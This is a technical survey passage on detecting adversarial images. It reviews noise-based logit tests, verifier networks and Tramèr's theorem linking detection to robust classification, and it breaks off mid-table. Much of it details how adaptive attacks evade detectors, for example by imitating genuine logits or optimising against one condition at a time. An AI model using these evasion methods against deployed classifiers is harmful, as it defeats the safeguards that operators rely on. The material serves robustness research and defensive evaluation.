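Adding noise to an adversarial image may weaken the perturbation without changing the predicted label. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) describes a test designed to detect this weakening from the logits. An attack fits its perturbation closely to one image, so noise should disrupt the perturbation more than it disrupts the picture, and the logits should shift back towards the original class.

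Suppose the network gives an input the label $y$. For every other class $z$, the detector measures how much noise $\eta$ raises the logit of $z$ relative to that of $y$:

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_z(x) - f_y(x)\big].$$

Some classes are easier to confuse than others, so the detector subtracts the mean change for clean images of class $y$ from the measured change and divides by the standard deviation. It averages the result over many noisy copies and flags the input if the average for any class $z$ reaches the threshold for that pair of classes. For example, noise might normally raise "cat" relative to "dog" by 0.2 in pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If it raises "cat" by an average of 2.0 in a new picture labelled "dog", the score is 6. The new picture is probably an altered picture of a cat, even if the network still labels every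 noisy copy "dog", so the detector can also suggest a corrected label.

Roth and colleagues reported detecting 99% of attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false positive rate of about 1%. The attacks used L-infinity budgets of 8/255 and 2/255, the smallest at which nearly all of them succeeded. The researchers also claimed that attackers who knew about the test could not evade it, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that later attackers exposed its flaws with an objective designed to do so.

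### A second network as verifier

A detector can also get a second prediction by giving the same image to another network. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) proposes a design in which the classifier stays fixed and a second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of it. The anomaly score is one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's label.

An untrained copy would be fooled along with the classifier, so the verifier trains on hard examples. Each training attack has three aims:

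1. The classifier should give the image a chosen wrong label.
2. The verifier should fail to recognise the true label.
3. The classifier's activations should resemble the "signature" of the wrong class, a set of up to 256 activations that best separate genuine members of the class from adversarial examples.

The verifier learns to give these images their true labels while keeping its outputs close to the classifier's on clean images. The signatures are used only during training.

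Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested each detector with attacks designed against it. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that the verifier accepted when its false positive rate was about 5%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| L2, 3.0 | 96% | 95% | 38% |

Four simpler detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, accepted 97 to 100% of inputs under the L-infinity attack. The verifier is clearly better but still misses the kind of attack it was trained on more than half the time.

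Perturbation size may explain much of the seemingly erratic variation in the L2 results across datasets. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 size of at most 1.74, so an L2 budget of 3.0 lets the attacker make much larger changes than those used to train the verifier. STL-10 images are larger, at a standard size of 96 by 96 pixels, so the same L-infinity budget allows an L2 size of up to 5.2, well above 3.0.

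The signatures did not help detection. Without them, the verifier accepted only 51% of the L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, though it was less accurate on clean images. A version trained without attacks accepted 99.8%. Most of the protection therefore comes from training the verifier to classify perturbed images correctly, which detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why the smallest perturbation is not always the stealthiest

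If an image lies at an L2 distance of 1 from a linear classifier's decision boundary, a perturbation of size 1.1 in the best direction puts it 0.1 past the boundary. If a detector then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each pixel value, the classifier gives the original label to 31% of the noisy copies. A perturbation of size 1.5 puts the image 0.5 past the boundary, and only 0.6% of the noisy copies get the original label. The larger perturbation is much harder for a stability test to catch, but it also moves the image further from the original, which gives a larger signal to a detector that measures distance in pixel space.

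Meng and Chen's results show this pattern. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting that fixes how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the others, and higher settings need larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, MagNet's reformer worked well at low confidence and its detectors worked well at high confidence. In between, the reformer was failing and the detectors were not yet effective. Meng and Chen call this range a "window of opportunity" for the attacker, although MagNet still stopped more than 80% of the attacks there. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) likewise reports that stronger attacks got past feature squeezing with little visible distortion.

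Perturbation size is not the whole explanation, though. Xu and colleagues were surprised that feature squeezing did worst against two of the oldest attacks, and suspected that their perturbations were too large to squeeze out. Their CIFAR-10 measurements only partly support this:

| Attack | Wrong label | L-infinity size | L2 size | Confidence in the wrong label | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
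| Single step | Any | 0.016 | 0.86 | 85% | 21% |
| Repeated steps | Any | 0.008 | 0.37 | 95% | 55% |
| Nearest boundary | Any | 0.028 | 0.24 | 73% | 77% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | Chosen | 0.012 | 0.45 | 98% | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Chosen | 0.034 | 0.29 | 98% | 100% |

The attack with repeated steps made smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack by both measures, yet the detector caught it far less often. The three attacks for which any wrong label counted as success were the hardest to catch, both here and on ImageNet. This may be because such an attack can change the prediction to a similar class, such as from cat to dog, which the squeezed copy still partly resembles. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

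Wang and colleagues raised a related doubt about distance-based detectors. They noted that Miller and colleagues had reported good results for small perturbations but had not tested their detector on larger, high-confidence ones. They then ran both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. The low-confidence attack made the wrong class only just the most probable, while the high-confidence attack raised its probability above 90%. The table converts their scores into the average true positive rate over false positive rates from 0 to 20%, for which guessing would give 10%.

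| Detector | Low-confidence attack | High-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 29% | 27% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 56% | 52% |
| Miller and colleagues | 80% | 80% |
| Logit test | 28% | 46% |
| Wang and colleagues | 95% | 94% |

The gap in the earlier evaluation did not matter here, since Miller and colleagues' detector did equally well on both attacks. The other results do not fit the simple account either. The first three detectors measure activations, and a more confident attack can push activations further into the normal region for the wrong class even as the pixels move away from normal. That may be why these detectors did no better when the changes were larger. The logit test did better on the high-confidence attack, although that attack should be harder for a stability test to detect. Perhaps noise can lower the wrong logit more when the perturbation has raised it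 further. The logit test's low scores are also far below the 99% first reported, on a different attack and network.

A larger change can therefore sometimes make an attack harder to detect. How much larger it needs to be depends on the detector, where the detector measures distance, and which wrong label the attack aims for.

### Combining the two kinds of detector

If unstable predictions reveal small perturbations and distance reveals large ones, a system with both detectors should be harder to evade, because an attacker needs an altered input that the network misclassifies, that keeps its wrong label under processing, and that the distance detector does not flag. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier detector with a similar aim, which combines a noise test with a count of the steps needed to push an image into another class. An image that has only just crossed a class boundary should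 need unusually few steps.

Combining detectors does not close the gap in principle, because an input can look normal and have a stable prediction that is wrong. Unaltered photographs already show this. MagNet mislabelled or rejected 13.2% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs, and its three detectors together were set to reject at most about 2.5%. It must therefore have accepted roughly one ordinary photograph in ten with a wrong label. Meng and Chen make the general point that a classifier and its defences together form a new classifier, and adversarial examples exist for it as long as its decisions sometimes differ from people's. (That alone does not put one within a small budget of any given image.)

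Every added detector brings its own false alarms. Keeping the total fixed requires higher thresholds, which can let through attacks that one detector alone would have caught. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues' combination of squeezers caught 92% of one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, while the best single squeezer caught 96%.

Combined defences have fared badly against attackers who know about them, and *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) shows that MagNet is one example. When Wang and colleagues attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it, they still needed larger perturbations and more steps to fool the classifier and detector together than to fool the classifier alone. The attack succeeded on every image when they set no limit on the size of the perturbation.

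## How detectors fail against an attacker who knows of them

An attacker who knows about a detector needs an altered input that the classifier mislabels and whose anomaly score stays below the threshold. Most anomaly scores, like logits, change smoothly with the input, so the attacker can work out how each small change affects both the logits and the anomaly score, and search for a perturbation that meets both conditions. The detector helps only to the extent that meeting both conditions takes a larger perturbation than fooling the classifier alone.

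### Why the second condition usually costs little

Suppose that the classifier's score and the anomaly score both respond linearly to small changes. Each score then has one direction in which it changes fastest. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the direction that changes the label fastest and the direction that raises the anomaly score fastest. If an attacker needs a perturbation with an L2 size of $m$ to change the label, the smallest one that changes it without raising the anomaly score at all has a size of

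$$\frac{m}{\sin\theta}.$$

The attacker drops the part of the perturbation that raises the anomaly score and lengthens the rest to compensate. The extra length depends on the angle between the original perturbation and the direction that raises the score. At 60 degrees, the perturbation has to be 15% larger, and at 30 degrees it has to be twice as large. At zero degrees, no perturbation works.

In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two directions picked at random in that space are typically within about one degree of a right angle. Evading a detector as well as fooling the classifier therefore requires a negligibly larger perturbation. Evading even 100 detectors with randomly chosen directions would make the perturbation only about 1.7% larger.

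Real detectors do better than random ones because their designers target the changes that attacks make, and neither score is really linear. But for the angle to be zero, the anomaly score would have to rise exactly as the label becomes wrong, and a detector that did this could nearly identify the correct label itself.

### Ten detectors and a stronger attack

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the subject. The designers of seven detectors had not released their code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those from the descriptions. They ran the tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Their attack searches for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label, and they judged each detector by how much it increased the size of the change needed.

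Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than expected even when the attacker was unaware of them, mainly because earlier tests had used weaker attacks. For example, Xin Li and Fuxin Li built a chain of simple classifiers that run on a network's inner layers, and any one classifier can reject the image. In their own tests on ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of attacks without a false alarm. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on digits, the first classifier caught 62% of attacks but also flagged 37% of clean images. The whole chain flagged 92% of clean images. The maximum mean discrepancy test used by Grosse and colleagues failed to detect a set of 100 attacked digits. On CIFAR-10, it failed even with 10,000 attacked photographs.

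Carlini and Wagner generally carried out the perfect-knowledge attack by treating the classifier and detector as a single classifier with an extra class, "altered", and searching for perturbations that led to a chosen ordinary class. Grosse and colleagues' trained detector had caught 98.5% of attacks on digits from an unaware attacker, but it caught none of these. The average L2 size of the perturbations rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. In the linear picture, that 10% increase corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees.

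The table gives the average L2 sizes for the detectors with comparable figures. The dropout detector runs the network on an image 30 times, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and flags the image if the predictions vary.

| Detector | Images | Caught when the attacker was unaware | L2 size without the detector | L2 size against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
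| Separate network, reading pixels | Digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network, reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | Digits | No figure | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | Digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

Five of the ten detectors made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. Dropout is hard to place in these groups because it increased the necessary change about fivefold on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call it the only detector they did not completely break. It still caught 60% of the digits altered by their first attack. They then looked for perturbations that gave the chosen label in many copies of the network at once, each with random units dropped, and this succeeded 98% of the time. An L2 change of 1.1 on a CIFAR-10 image is the same size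 as moving every value by about 5 levels out of 255, and they judged the results indistinguishable from the originals.

### Why results on digits did not carry over

Most detectors that gave some protection on MNIST digits gave much less on CIFAR-10 photographs. Kernel density, for example, gave the most protection of any detector on MNIST but was useless on CIFAR-10.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector worked on digit images because their borders are black. The last 74 of the 784 principal components, which mostly cover border pixels, account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance, and the detector caught standard attacks because they changed these components. Carlini and Wagner avoided detection by changing only the earlier components.

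The size of a perturbation also means different things on the two datasets. People begin to notice changes to a digit at an L2 size of 3.81, which is more than the distance between Goodfellow's 7 and 9. The kernel density detector therefore forced the attacker to make fairly large changes to digits, but none of the detectors did so on CIFAR-10.

A defence can also look good because its designers compare it with a weak baseline. Bhagoji and colleagues reduced each digit to its first few principal components before classifying it, so that the attacker could use only those. Fooling the best version took a perturbation nearly three times as large as fooling the same network with all 784 components. But almost any ordinary undefended convolutional network was harder to fool than this defended network, and more accurate on clean digits.

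### Evading the logit test

Roth and colleagues' test flags an image if adding noise moves its logits towards another class. They tried an attack designed with knowledge of the test, which made the wrong label survive noise, and the test held up. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) showed that a different attack could evade the test.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains why. The test in effect measures how much noise reduces the predicted class's lead over another class, on average. It catches an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary because the wrong class has only a small lead, which noise reverses. It also catches a more forceful attack because the wrong class has an abnormally large lead, which noise reduces sharply. Making the perturbation resistant to noise does not stop the initial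 lead from being abnormally large.

Both teams therefore aimed for logits that looked ordinary. Hosseini and colleagues made each altered image's logits resemble the average logits of genuine images in the wrong class, with and without noise. They used CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table shows the share of attacked images flagged by the logit test and by a small neural network they trained on the same logits, at one of the four noise levels they tested.

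| Attack | Logit test, 1% false positives | Logit test, 5% false positives | Trained network, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | 96.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Made to survive noise | 3.6% | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Made to imitate genuine logits | 0.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The logit test flagged at most 2.2% of these attacked images at any noise level (last row), so it flagged them less often than genuine ones. Tramèr and colleagues got a similar result by making an attacked image's logits match those of one genuine image from another class. Matching the logits alone reduced detection to 17%, and also accounting for noise reduced it to zero.

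Hosseini and colleagues trained a new detector on the imitation attacks, and it caught 62.7% of them with 5% false positives. An attack aimed at the new detector reduced the detection rate to 1.7%. They then alternated between attacking and retraining, but the final detector caught only 2.9%. Metzen and colleagues had more success with repeated retraining, perhaps because their detector took its input from an inner layer, which holds much more information than ten logits.

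Hosseini and colleagues argue that the attacker could imitate the property the test relied on because the classifier does not need that property to classify well. They conclude that logits cannot reveal adversarial examples, but experiments on one network and one dataset cannot establish that in general. Tramèr and colleagues point out that classifiers trained to resist perturbations were not tested. Copying the logits of another class is hard with such a classifier, so the attack by Hosseini and colleagues would probably work less well.

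### Combining weak detectors

If each detector catches some attacks, running several at once might catch them all. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this on three defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses*.

The first defence attacked was Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing, which compares a model's predictions before and after simplifying the image. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed images by an average L2 distance of 0.21 when there was no defence. The average stayed at 0.21 against median smoothing alone and rose to 0.95 against coarser colours alone. It was 0.60 against the two combined, and the attack worked on every image. Predictions were even more stable for the altered images than for the originals, with an average anomaly score of 0.17 compared with 0.23.

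The combination should not be easier to beat than one of its parts, because an image that keeps its wrong label under both kinds of processing also keeps it under each one. The attack on coarser colours therefore probably missed smaller perturbations that would have worked. All such L2 figures are upper limits on the size of perturbation an attacker needs, because a better attack might find a smaller one.

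On digits, combining the squeezers raised the average change an attacker needed from 1.38 to 4.76. He et al. call a change of this size very small, but that understates it, because images of a 7 and a 9 can be close together to begin with.

The next defence combined a general classifier with specialists trained on classes that attacks often confuse. High-confidence attacks on digits needed changes only 6% larger than against a single classifier. The team also combined three unrelated detectors from Carlini and Wagner's study (kernel density and the two separate networks) and flagged a CIFAR-10 image if any of the three did. The attacker's average L2 change rose 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still equivalent to changing each pixel value by less than one level out of 255.

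A more promising design, by Hu and colleagues, combines two tests that seem to require opposite things of an image. The first requires the prediction to be stable under noise, which keeps attackers away from the decision boundary. The second counts the steps needed to push the image into another class, and rejects images that need too many. An attack that moves further past the boundary to pass the first test should therefore fail the second.

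Tramèr and colleagues found images that passed both of the detector's tests. They made a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched along the straight line between it and the original. That line often contained an image far enough from the boundary to withstand noise but close enough to look normal. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet without setting off the detector. The detector had to leave room between the two tests because genuine images must pass both.

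### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Almost none of the designers whose detectors Carlini and Wagner studied had tried an adaptive attack. By 2020, designers were testing nearly all new defences against one. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences to see whether these tests were good enough, and reduced the accuracy of every one below what its designers had claimed. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

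Five of the thirteen defences included a detection step. Two were the logit test and Hu and colleagues' detector, and a third protected speech recognition. It transcribed the first half of a recording separately and checked that the result matched the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tested it with an attack on both transcripts, which often failed even with no limit on how much it could change the sound. Tramèr and colleagues took this to indicate an error in the test, because an attacker with no limit should always succeed. Their own, nearly identical attack fooled the system every time. The median L-infinity change rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

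Another defence combined several networks and random sampling with a check for unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that its image classifier relied on features from a standard pretrained network. They altered each image until those features matched those of a genuine image from another class, so everything computed from them also looked genuine. The attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. On digits, the classifier's randomness made it misread 5 to 10% of unaltered images, so an attacker could submit the same digit repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

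The remaining detector, by Yin and colleagues, held up best. It trained a separate detector for each class to reject perturbed images from other classes. Tramèr and colleagues at first thought the designers had done everything right and expected the defence to resist their attack. But the designers' own attack could needlessly raise the scores of detectors that did not matter for the chosen label. After Tramèr and colleagues corrected this, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, at a false positive rate of 5% and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

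These levels of protection are modest but real, and further attempts to lower them reduced them by only about one percentage point. But even the better version did worse than adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to label perturbed images correctly.

### When fooling the classifier and the detector conflict

An informed attacker usually adds the two aims, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, into one objective, with a weight that sets how much the detector matters. Metzen and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on this weight. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain how such an attack can fail against a weak detector. It may keep lowering an anomaly score that is already well below the threshold, using up the perturbation budget while the classifier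 still gives the correct label. It may also keep pushing the classifier further towards a wrong label it already gives, while the detector still flags the input. A weight that works at the start of the search may be wrong by the end.

Their attack works only on whichever condition the image does not yet meet. One version also avoids changes that would undo progress on the other condition. They tried it on four detectors that nobody had previously broken:

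- The honeypot detector trains the classifier with hidden patterns that attacks tend to rediscover, then looks for their traces.
- Dense-layer analysis uses a trained network to examine the classifier's activations.
- Sensitivity inconsistency compares the classifier with a second network that processes a transformed version of the image.
- The steganalysis detector looks for disturbed relationships between neighbouring pixels, a method borrowed from the search for hidden messages.

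The table shows the share of images that received a wrong label chosen by the attacker without setting off the detector. Where both versions of the attack were tried, it shows the result of the more successful one.

| Detector | Designers' own tests | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
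| Dense-layer analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The larger perturbation budget is about 8/255. Under the smaller budget, the attack on dense-layer analysis succeeded only 44% of the time when the detector rejected half of all genuine images. Detectors can therefore make a difference when the budget is very small, but hardly any operator could accept that many false alarms.

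The steganalysis result is weaker evidence about the original detector, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with a different final classifier. For the other three detectors, they used the designers' code or models, and the designers of the honeypot detector and dense-layer analysis confirmed that the altered images evaded their detectors.

### Attackers with less than full knowledge

Defenders can object that a real attacker will rarely have the detector's parameters. Hosseini and colleagues answer with a traditional rule of security engineering, in Claude Shannon's words: "The enemy knows the system." Designers are prudent to assume this because secrets leak, but the assumption leaves open how much less effective an attack is without the parameters.

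Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knows the detector's design but not its trained parameters. They split the training data in half. The defender trained a system on one half, and the attacker trained a copy on the other, made adversarial examples against the copy, and submitted them to the real system. On digits without a detector, 98% of the examples worked, and their perturbations had an average L2 size of 5.1. When both sides used Grosse and colleagues' trained detector, 98% still worked, and the average size rose only to 5.3.

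Keeping the detector's parameters secret therefore increased the L2 change an attacker needed by 4%. Keeping the classifier secret, which does not require a detector, made far more difference, since an attacker with full access needed an L2 change of only about 2.

The other limited-knowledge tests gave similar results:

- Against Metzen and colleagues' type of detector, examples made on a copy of the detector worked 84% of the time, when the attacker had the real classifier. Perturbations 28% larger raised this to 98%.
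- Against kernel density, an attacker with 5% of the training data could build a substitute good enough to succeed with no increase in perturbation size.
- Against dropout, 90% of the examples worked on a network trained on different data. A 15% larger perturbation raised this to 98%.

These copies were unusually good, with the same design and training procedure as the original and data from the same collection. Tramèr and colleagues warn that attacks prepared on a substitute are often weak, and that even the best typically succeed less than half the time. This is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's result, because they let the perturbation grow until it worked, whereas most later tests limit its size. Kaya and colleagues' attack on statistical tests also became much less effective when the attacker had to prepare it on a different network.

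An attacker who guesses the wrong type of detector may also do badly. He et al. took adversarial examples designed to evade one of three detectors and tried them on the other two.

| Designed to evade | Also evaded the network reading pixels | Also evaded the network reading inner layers | Also evaded kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network reading pixels | | 43% | 96% |
| Network reading inner layers | 51% | | 92% |
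| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | |

So the objection has some force if the attacker does not know the type of detector and cannot copy the classifier, but little if only the detector's parameters are secret. An attacker who can submit inputs may not need a copy. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks using only the system's final label can match those with full access, though only after many queries.

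### What evasion costs the attacker

Defenders can also reply that a detector is worthwhile if it makes attacks harder, even if it does not stop them. But the attacks take little computing time. Those by He and colleagues took at most three minutes per image, and Bryniarski and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 attacks in a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

Expertise is a greater obstacle for the attacker. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt against dropout failed, and Tramèr and colleagues insist that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand for a specific defence. The leading automatic tool at the time could not be applied to many defences with detectors. The need for a hand-designed attack may deter attackers with limited skill, but once someone has designed one, others can reuse it for as long as the defence stays the same.

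The larger perturbation may matter least, because on photographs it was usually still invisible, and many attackers do not need their changes to be invisible.

### What a credible evaluation requires

Carlini and Wagner's recommendations and those of Tramèr and colleagues together set a fairly demanding standard:

1. The main test is a strong attack on the classifier and detector together, designed for that detector and run until further effort stops helping. Surviving an attack that broke some earlier defence is only a preliminary check.
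2. The results give true positive rates at a fixed, low false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest 1%.
3. The tests cover more than handwritten digits and include a good undefended classifier for comparison.
4. The designers release their code so that others can attack the system.

Tramèr and colleagues also describe checks for a faulty attack. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector should nearly always do better than one designed without it, extra steps should not make it worse, and it should succeed every time if the perturbation can be any size.

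Judging by the six detectors from 2025 and 2026 described in earlier sections, recent evaluations only partly meet this standard. SAEgis was not tested against an informed attacker, and the adaptive tests of GeoDetect and GraphRectify each showed one of these warning signs. The tests of the student–teacher detector, USAD and the verifier network are more convincing, partly because the designers reported attacks that seriously weakened their detectors.

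In all six cases, however, the designers tested their own detectors. The same was true of most of the detectors that Tramèr and colleagues and Bryniarski and colleagues later broke.

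## Why detecting perturbations is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly

An expert usually has to design a new attack to show that a detector fails, and until then it is hard to tell whether the reported results are believable. Tramèr proved a theorem that offers a quicker check. If a detector withstands every perturbation up to some budget, one can use it to build a classifier, though one far too slow to use, that correctly labels every input perturbed by up to half that budget. Progress on robust classifiers has been slow and well documented, so if a detector's results imply a huge leap in robust classification, they are probably wrong.

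### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr's definition of robustness lets a system reject altered inputs but not unaltered ones. The robust risk with detection is the share of inputs on which the system fails to meet that definition:

$$R_{\text{det}}^{\varepsilon}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y\ \text{ or }\ f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right].$$

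Here $y$ is the correct label, $\bot$ means "reject", $d$ is the distance that measures the perturbation, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maximum means that one successful perturbation is enough for a failure. The ordinary robust risk is the same quantity for a classifier that cannot reject, so it equals one minus the robust accuracy.

The theorem starts from a detector whose robust risk with detection is $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon$. It gives a classifier whose robust risk is at most $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$, and which is at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs. The classifier works as follows:

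1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an input that the detector accepts, and use that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take a picture $x$ on which the detector does not fail, and let an attacker move it to $\hat{x}$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search will find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may find another accepted input $x'$ instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far that can be from the original:

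$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector correctly labels everything it accepts within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is also correct. The classifier can therefore fail only on pictures where the detector also fails.

Suppose that inputs are points on a line, with a normal cat at 0 and a normal truck at 10. A detector accepts everything from −1 to 1 as a cat and everything from 9 to 11 as a truck, and rejects the rest. It is robust at a distance of 8, because moving either input by up to 8 does not bring it into the other's region. By the theorem, there is then a classifier that is robust at a distance of 4, which works by searching for accepted points within 4 of its input. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted points only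 between 0 and 1, and correctly outputs "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 6, the classifier searches from 2 to 10, finds only points accepted as trucks, and misclassifies the input, which the detector would still have rejected.

The factor of two comes from the space between the classes. An attacker who can move inputs by 5 can bring both the cat and the truck to the same point. A classifier has to give that point one label, so it can't be right about both. A detector can reject the point instead.

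Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the three, the receiver gets a string that is neither, and knows there has been an error. The receiver can try to correct it by choosing the nearer valid string, but this works only if noise flipped a single bit. Tramèr's classifier treats unaltered images like the valid strings.

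The search makes the classifier impractical. Within an L-infinity distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so there are up to 10²⁹³¹ images to check. A gradient search might find an accepted image quickly, but this isn't guaranteed with a neural network.

However, the construction needs no extra training data, because it uses the finished detector as it is. Proofs that limit all robust classifiers, including slow ones, therefore carry over to detectors, but proofs that robust classification takes too much computing time do not. For example, Tsipras and colleagues showed that on certain tasks, any classifier with high enough accuracy on unaltered inputs must have a robust risk of at least some $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon$, so any equally accurate detector has a robust risk with detection of at least $\beta$ at distance $2\varepsilon$.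 Tramèr's paper gives this distance as $\varepsilon/2$, which looks like a slip, since the theorem supports only the weaker claim at $2\varepsilon$.

### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of another input that the classifier labels differently.

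Suppose the classifier is robust on $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ to $\hat{x}$, up to $\varepsilon$ away. The midpoint between them is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, because it is close enough to $x$. The detector accepts $\hat{x}$ only if everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it has the same label, and that includes the midpoint, so an accepted $\hat{x}$ has the correct label. (Every norm provides such a midpoint, but some other distances do not.)

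Unlike the first construction, this one can reduce accuracy on unaltered images, because it rejects those that lie close to a decision boundary. The detector's accuracy on unaltered images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. The corresponding detector would be robust at 8/255 on the same share of images, but it would reject or mislabel about 21% of unaltered images.

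Being able to reject inputs could help robustness quite a lot, judging by Tramèr's own figures, although he concludes that it does not help, "or at least, not much". The robust classifier he used as a benchmark for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 scored 66% at a distance of 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2.0. By the converse, a detector could reach 66% at a distance of 1.7, where the classifier alone would score between 10% and 30%. Although the detector would need an exhaustive search and would lose about a third of unaltered images, doubling the distance matters a great deal when robust accuracy falls this steeply.

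### When rejection has a cost

Robust risk with detection treats rejecting an altered input as harmless, even if the alteration is tiny. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) argue that this can hide a serious weakness. They tested CCAT, a training method by Stutz and colleagues, on handwritten digits with an L-infinity budget of 0.4. It rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.5%. But changes of at most 0.02 per pixel could make the system reject 99.3% of the digits. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working could do so with almost invisible changes.

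Chen and colleagues therefore require the system to label small perturbations correctly and allow it to reject only larger ones. For problems with two classes, they generalise the converse. Suppose the system must correctly label every change up to $\alpha\varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and may reject changes from there up to $\varepsilon$. If it rejects every input within $\delta\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, the underlying classifier has to be robust at a distance of

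$$\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\varepsilon,\ (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon\}.$$

The best choice is $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$, which makes this distance $(1+\alpha)\,\varepsilon/2$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives $\varepsilon/2$, which is Tramèr's factor of two. If the system must correctly label changes up to half the budget ($\alpha = 1/2$), the classifier must be robust at three quarters of the budget. Rejection therefore helps less when an operator needs an answer more often. Chen and colleagues also show that their bound is tight, meaning that for some data no system can do better. Their training method, based on this analysis, reduced the combined loss from wrong labels and rejections on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

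### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. He chose papers that reported either a robust accuracy or specific pairs of error rates, since an area under the ROC curve does not give a useful bound. Where a paper gave error rates, he subtracted the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the error rate on unaltered images from 100%. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves a claimed robust accuracy of at least 56%. The bound is conservative because the same image may be counted in more than one of the rates.

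The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The table shows nine of the 14, all from earlier sections.

| Detector | Images | Budget for the detector | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Digits | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
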